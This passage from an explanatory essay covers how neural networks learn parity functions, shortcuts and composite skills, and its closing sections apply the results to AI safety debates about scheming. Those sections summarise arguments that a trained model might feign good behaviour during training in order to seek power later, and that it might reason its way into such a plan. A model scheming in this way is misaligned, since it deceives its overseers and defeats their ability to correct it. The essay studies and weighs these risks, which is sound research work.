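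2. The weights on x₃ grow exponentially. The part of each unit that helps to compute XOR also grows exponentially, but from far behind. The correlation between x₃ and the label pushes every unit from the first step, whereas the push towards XOR depends on the small random weights on bits 1 and 2. This gives the shortcut a head start of roughly √n. By the end of the phase, the network's answer equals x₃ on almost every input.
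3. For most of the run, the weights on x₃ grow more and more slowly, and the XOR part hardly grows at all.

The logistic loss explains the third phase. Its gradient weights each example by the probability the network gives to the wrong label, which is ½ for every example at the start. Suppose x₃ matches the label on 99% of examples, and the network now predicts with 99% confidence that the label equals x₃. The examples where x₃ matches the label have weight 0.01 each, and the rest have weight 0.99 each. The average weight is about 0.02, one twenty-fifth of its starting value.

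In a staircase, by contrast, learning x₁ helps the network find x₁x₂, because the two terms share a bit. The shortcut shares no bits with the XOR, so learning it gives no information about bits 1 and 2. Learning the shortcut also removes most of the error that would have driven the network to find those bits.

The theorem does not cover longer runs or a fixed λ. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations with 100 bits and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. In the calculation, the weight on x₃ stops growing when the network's confidence in x₃ equals x₃'s true accuracy. The XOR part then grows exponentially at a rate of

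2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, 0.09 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut, but takes longer when the shortcut is more reliable. In simulations with a large enough λ, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network could eventually classify both kinds of input correctly. Other units still detected x₃, so the network also kept the shortcut.

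This separation supports Deep Feature Reweighting, a repair method that retrains only the last layer. The method assumes that the network has already learned the true feature but gives it too little weight. But this assumption fails under the theorem's conditions, because the network has barely learned the XOR feature.

### Predictive features and available features

Earlier experiments had shown a similar pattern. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with several features of different complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs when using only that feature. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simplest feature separates the two classes, while each of the other features alternates between the classes in five bands, as a parity on four bits does.

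Shah and colleagues then scrambled some of the features in the test data. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, but when all the complex features were scrambled instead, the networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one. Providing more complex features did not change these results. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such evidence comes from partly artificial data, such as images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, where the features are easier to identify.

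Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied the two independently in generated data and found that networks sometimes relied on the more available feature even when another was more predictive. According to their theory, this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units but does not occur in a linear network. On more natural images, standard vision networks also relied on inessential features more than the statistics of the data alone would justify.

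In these terms, a large parity has perfect predictivity and almost no availability. Most features are harder to classify. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the measure does not fully separate availability from predictivity. The measure also failed to detect a second shortcut that the network learned more slowly than the first.

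### Hundreds of parities in one network

A shortcut can hinder a network from learning the rule it replaces, but many skills have little effect on each other, and some make others easier to learn. Researchers study these cases with collections of parities.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, and that training adds the most often useful ones first. They tested this on a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks, each with its own secret set of three task bits. The label is the parity of those three bits. The i-th subtask occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so a batch of 20,000 examples contains about 6,900 from the most common subtask and about one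 from the rarest.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that a network learns each skill gradually.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that the subtasks hardly interact because the network learns the frequent ones well before it makes much progress on the rest. How fast the average loss falls is less settled. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that this speed depends on the optimiser's settings and does not exactly match either the quantization model or the rival Domino model.

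### A parity that networks learn only with its parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the task so that one skill could build on others. Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit has its own secret set of four task bits, and the sets do not overlap. If one control bit is on, the label is the parity of its four task bits. If all four are on, the label is the parity of all 16 task bits in the four sets.

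They trained networks with hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, using the Adam optimiser. One group of 40 networks trained only on the sixteen-bit task, in batches of 2,000 examples, and none learned it from two billion examples. Another 40 networks, with two hidden layers, trained on batches of 10,000, with 2,000 examples from the sixteen-bit task and 2,000 from each of the four-bit tasks. Of these, 27 learned the sixteen-bit parity within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. Only a fifth of those 200 million were sixteen-bit examples, so a typical successful network needed at most 40 million of them, a fiftieth of the number seen by the networks trained on the sixteen-bit task alone.

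There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose sixteen bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities and the second combines their values, so the network never has to find sixteen bits at once. In terms of leaps, the network finds the relevant bits four at a time through the small tasks, and the large task adds no new ones.

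Networks with one hidden layer were slower and succeeded in only 19 of 40 runs, which supports this explanation. But they learned faster than networks trained only on the sixteen-bit task, so the smaller tasks must also help in some way that does not depend on a second layer.

The small tasks work much like intermediate supervision, except that the sixteen-bit examples had no labels for their parts. The network learned the parts from other examples, as it might from a large and varied body of text. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that narrow training is often enough in practice. A self-driving car, for instance, does not need to learn from general text first.

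A network may also learn a composite skill without using the simpler skills that make it up. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that the time a network takes to learn a skill is roughly proportional to the skill's difficulty, given the skills the network already has, divided by the share of examples that require the skill. The share matters because a gradient averages over examples, so if one example in a hundred requires a skill, the other 99 dilute its signal.

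To test this, they paired a parent task, a parity, with a child task. The child's label is the NAND of the parent's value and a second parity, so it is 0 only if both are 1. When child examples were 1.1 times as common as parent examples, the networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently without building on the parents. Only the frequencies differed between the two cases. The experiment used only three random seeds.

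NAND also allows partial progress. A network that knows one of the two values can answer correctly whenever that value is 0. In a related experiment, the loss paused at half a bit, the level this predicts. With XOR, knowing one value would not help.

### Arguments about scheming

Some arguments about AI safety use simplicity to predict a trained model's goals, which are much harder to define than a parity. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He calls such a model a schemer.

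One reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. Many long-term goals could motivate a model to scheme, because power is useful for almost any of them, whereas a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so without further information one should expect training to produce a schemer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes an argument of the same form about superintelligent systems, in which only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival.

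A related argument is that a bias towards simple algorithms could lead SGD to produce schemers. A schemer's goal could be the simplest of all the goals that lead to scheming, whereas a non-schemer's goal has to fit what the trainers reward. Carlsmith discusses a version by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to express the model's algorithm. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses, because a network that uses fewer for one purpose has more left for others.

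He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its trainers want, so it can save only on the connection between a concept and the model's motivation. Even if the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits can point to any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

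A schemer may also need extra parameters to work out when to behave well and when to stop. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument because the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly all the functions that fit those 992 give wrong answers to most of the others. Yet networks trained on such examples learn to add new numbers. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

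They also argue that the known biases of networks make scheming less likely. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues that it could succeed.

Several replies to the essay defend a weighted version of the counting argument, which counts networks instead of functions. Because random networks favour simple functions, this version correctly predicts that networks generalise, but most of the weight could still fall on goals that nobody intended. Another reply is that the mistake about overfitting shows only that SGD favours some functions over others. Without knowing which goals SGD favours, we have no reason to be confident that it avoids those that lead to scheming.

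The debate also draws on an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. This resembles the XOR simulations, in which a large enough share of counterexamples let the network learn the true rule. Critics reply that the agent was far too limited to scheme. They argue that a model that understood its training could behave as intended on the counterexamples whatever its goal was, so training on them would not change the goal.

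### Testing the arguments against parity

Parity shows that a short description does not make training likely to find a function, and the same could be true of goals. Carlsmith similarly doubts that SGD simply selects the simplest long-term goal. If it did, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, which played no part in its training. He finds this implausible, partly because the idea ignores the path that SGD takes. The comparison with Bayesian sampling showed that this path matters a great deal for parity.

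Parity also weakens Belrose and Pope's case. Abbe and Sandon's network memorised its grid images without generalising, as a count of functions would predict, although the same method gives the wrong prediction for addition. Because goals might resemble either case, the method's failure on addition does not show what training does to them.

The argument from abrupt changes in behaviour depends on how one measures them. Unlike parity, which is highly sensitive, a rule that applies only in a rare situation has low average sensitivity. If a model behaves differently only when twenty particular bits are all on, the average sensitivity of that rule is 20/2¹⁹, or about 0.00004, so a preference for low average sensitivity does not exclude it. However, if the situation never occurs in training, the loss does not depend on what the model would do in it.

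The difficulty of learning a function also depends on what the network has already learned. A new network could not learn the sixteen-bit parity, but one that was also learning its parts learned it much more easily. A language model is trained on text about deception, long-term planning and the training of AI systems before it is trained to be an assistant. If scheming mainly combines abilities learned from this text, the model might have little left to learn. Carlsmith's estimate of how much it takes to point to a concept also suggests this.

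But a network that has the parts will not necessarily combine them. In the sixteen-bit experiment, training on the labels rewarded networks for combining the parts correctly. A schemer, by definition, behaves well in training, so it need not score higher than a model that sincerely does what its trainers want. Training would have to produce scheming as a side effect, or through a series of intermediate dispositions that each improve the score. No parity experiment tests whether such a series exists.

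The shortcut results suggest a more modest risk, that a model might first learn an imperfect goal, such as pleasing the people who rate its answers, and keep it after learning the intended one, just as the network kept x₃ after it learned XOR. This is only an analogy, because those experiments measured features of inputs, not goals.

### How often natural tasks resemble parity

These comparisons matter less if natural tasks seldom resemble parity, and there is good evidence that many do not, including the correlated features of photographs and the rarity of high leaps. Language also seems to allow partial progress. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, predicted about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as it does on a parity subtask, but on most tokens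 it improved at several sizes, which suggests that many skills each contribute a little to the prediction.

Other findings suggest that parts of natural tasks are harder to learn directly. Minniti and colleagues cite a 2026 study of language models at successive stages of training, in which the models learned component tasks before composite ones. They also cite work that found sudden improvements on groups of examples, which were not visible in the average loss. Neither finding shows that the composite tasks would have been impossible to learn without their parts, as the sixteen-bit parity apparently was. Ordinary text does contain some extreme cases, such as passwords scrambled by functions like SHA-256.

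The success of language models cannot show how common such cases are, because people notice the patterns that models learn but have no simple way to count the ones that models miss. If a text follows a rule that gradients cannot detect, the model's loss on it is the same as if the text were random.

### Learning from labels and reasoning

Even for tasks that do resemble parity, the lower bounds apply only to what training can extract from labelled examples, not to what a trained model can work out when it runs. GPT-5-Thinking solved the ten-bit parity of Singhal and colleagues without any change to its weights. The examples stayed separate in its prompt, so the model could solve them as equations instead of averaging them.

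A model could likewise arrive at scheming by reasoning. If it already had a long-term goal and understood its situation, it might conclude that behaving well now would help it achieve that goal later. SGD would then not have to find the whole strategy through its effect on the training score, so the hardness of parity offers no protection against a model capable of this reasoning. The model would still need a goal that made scheming worthwhile.
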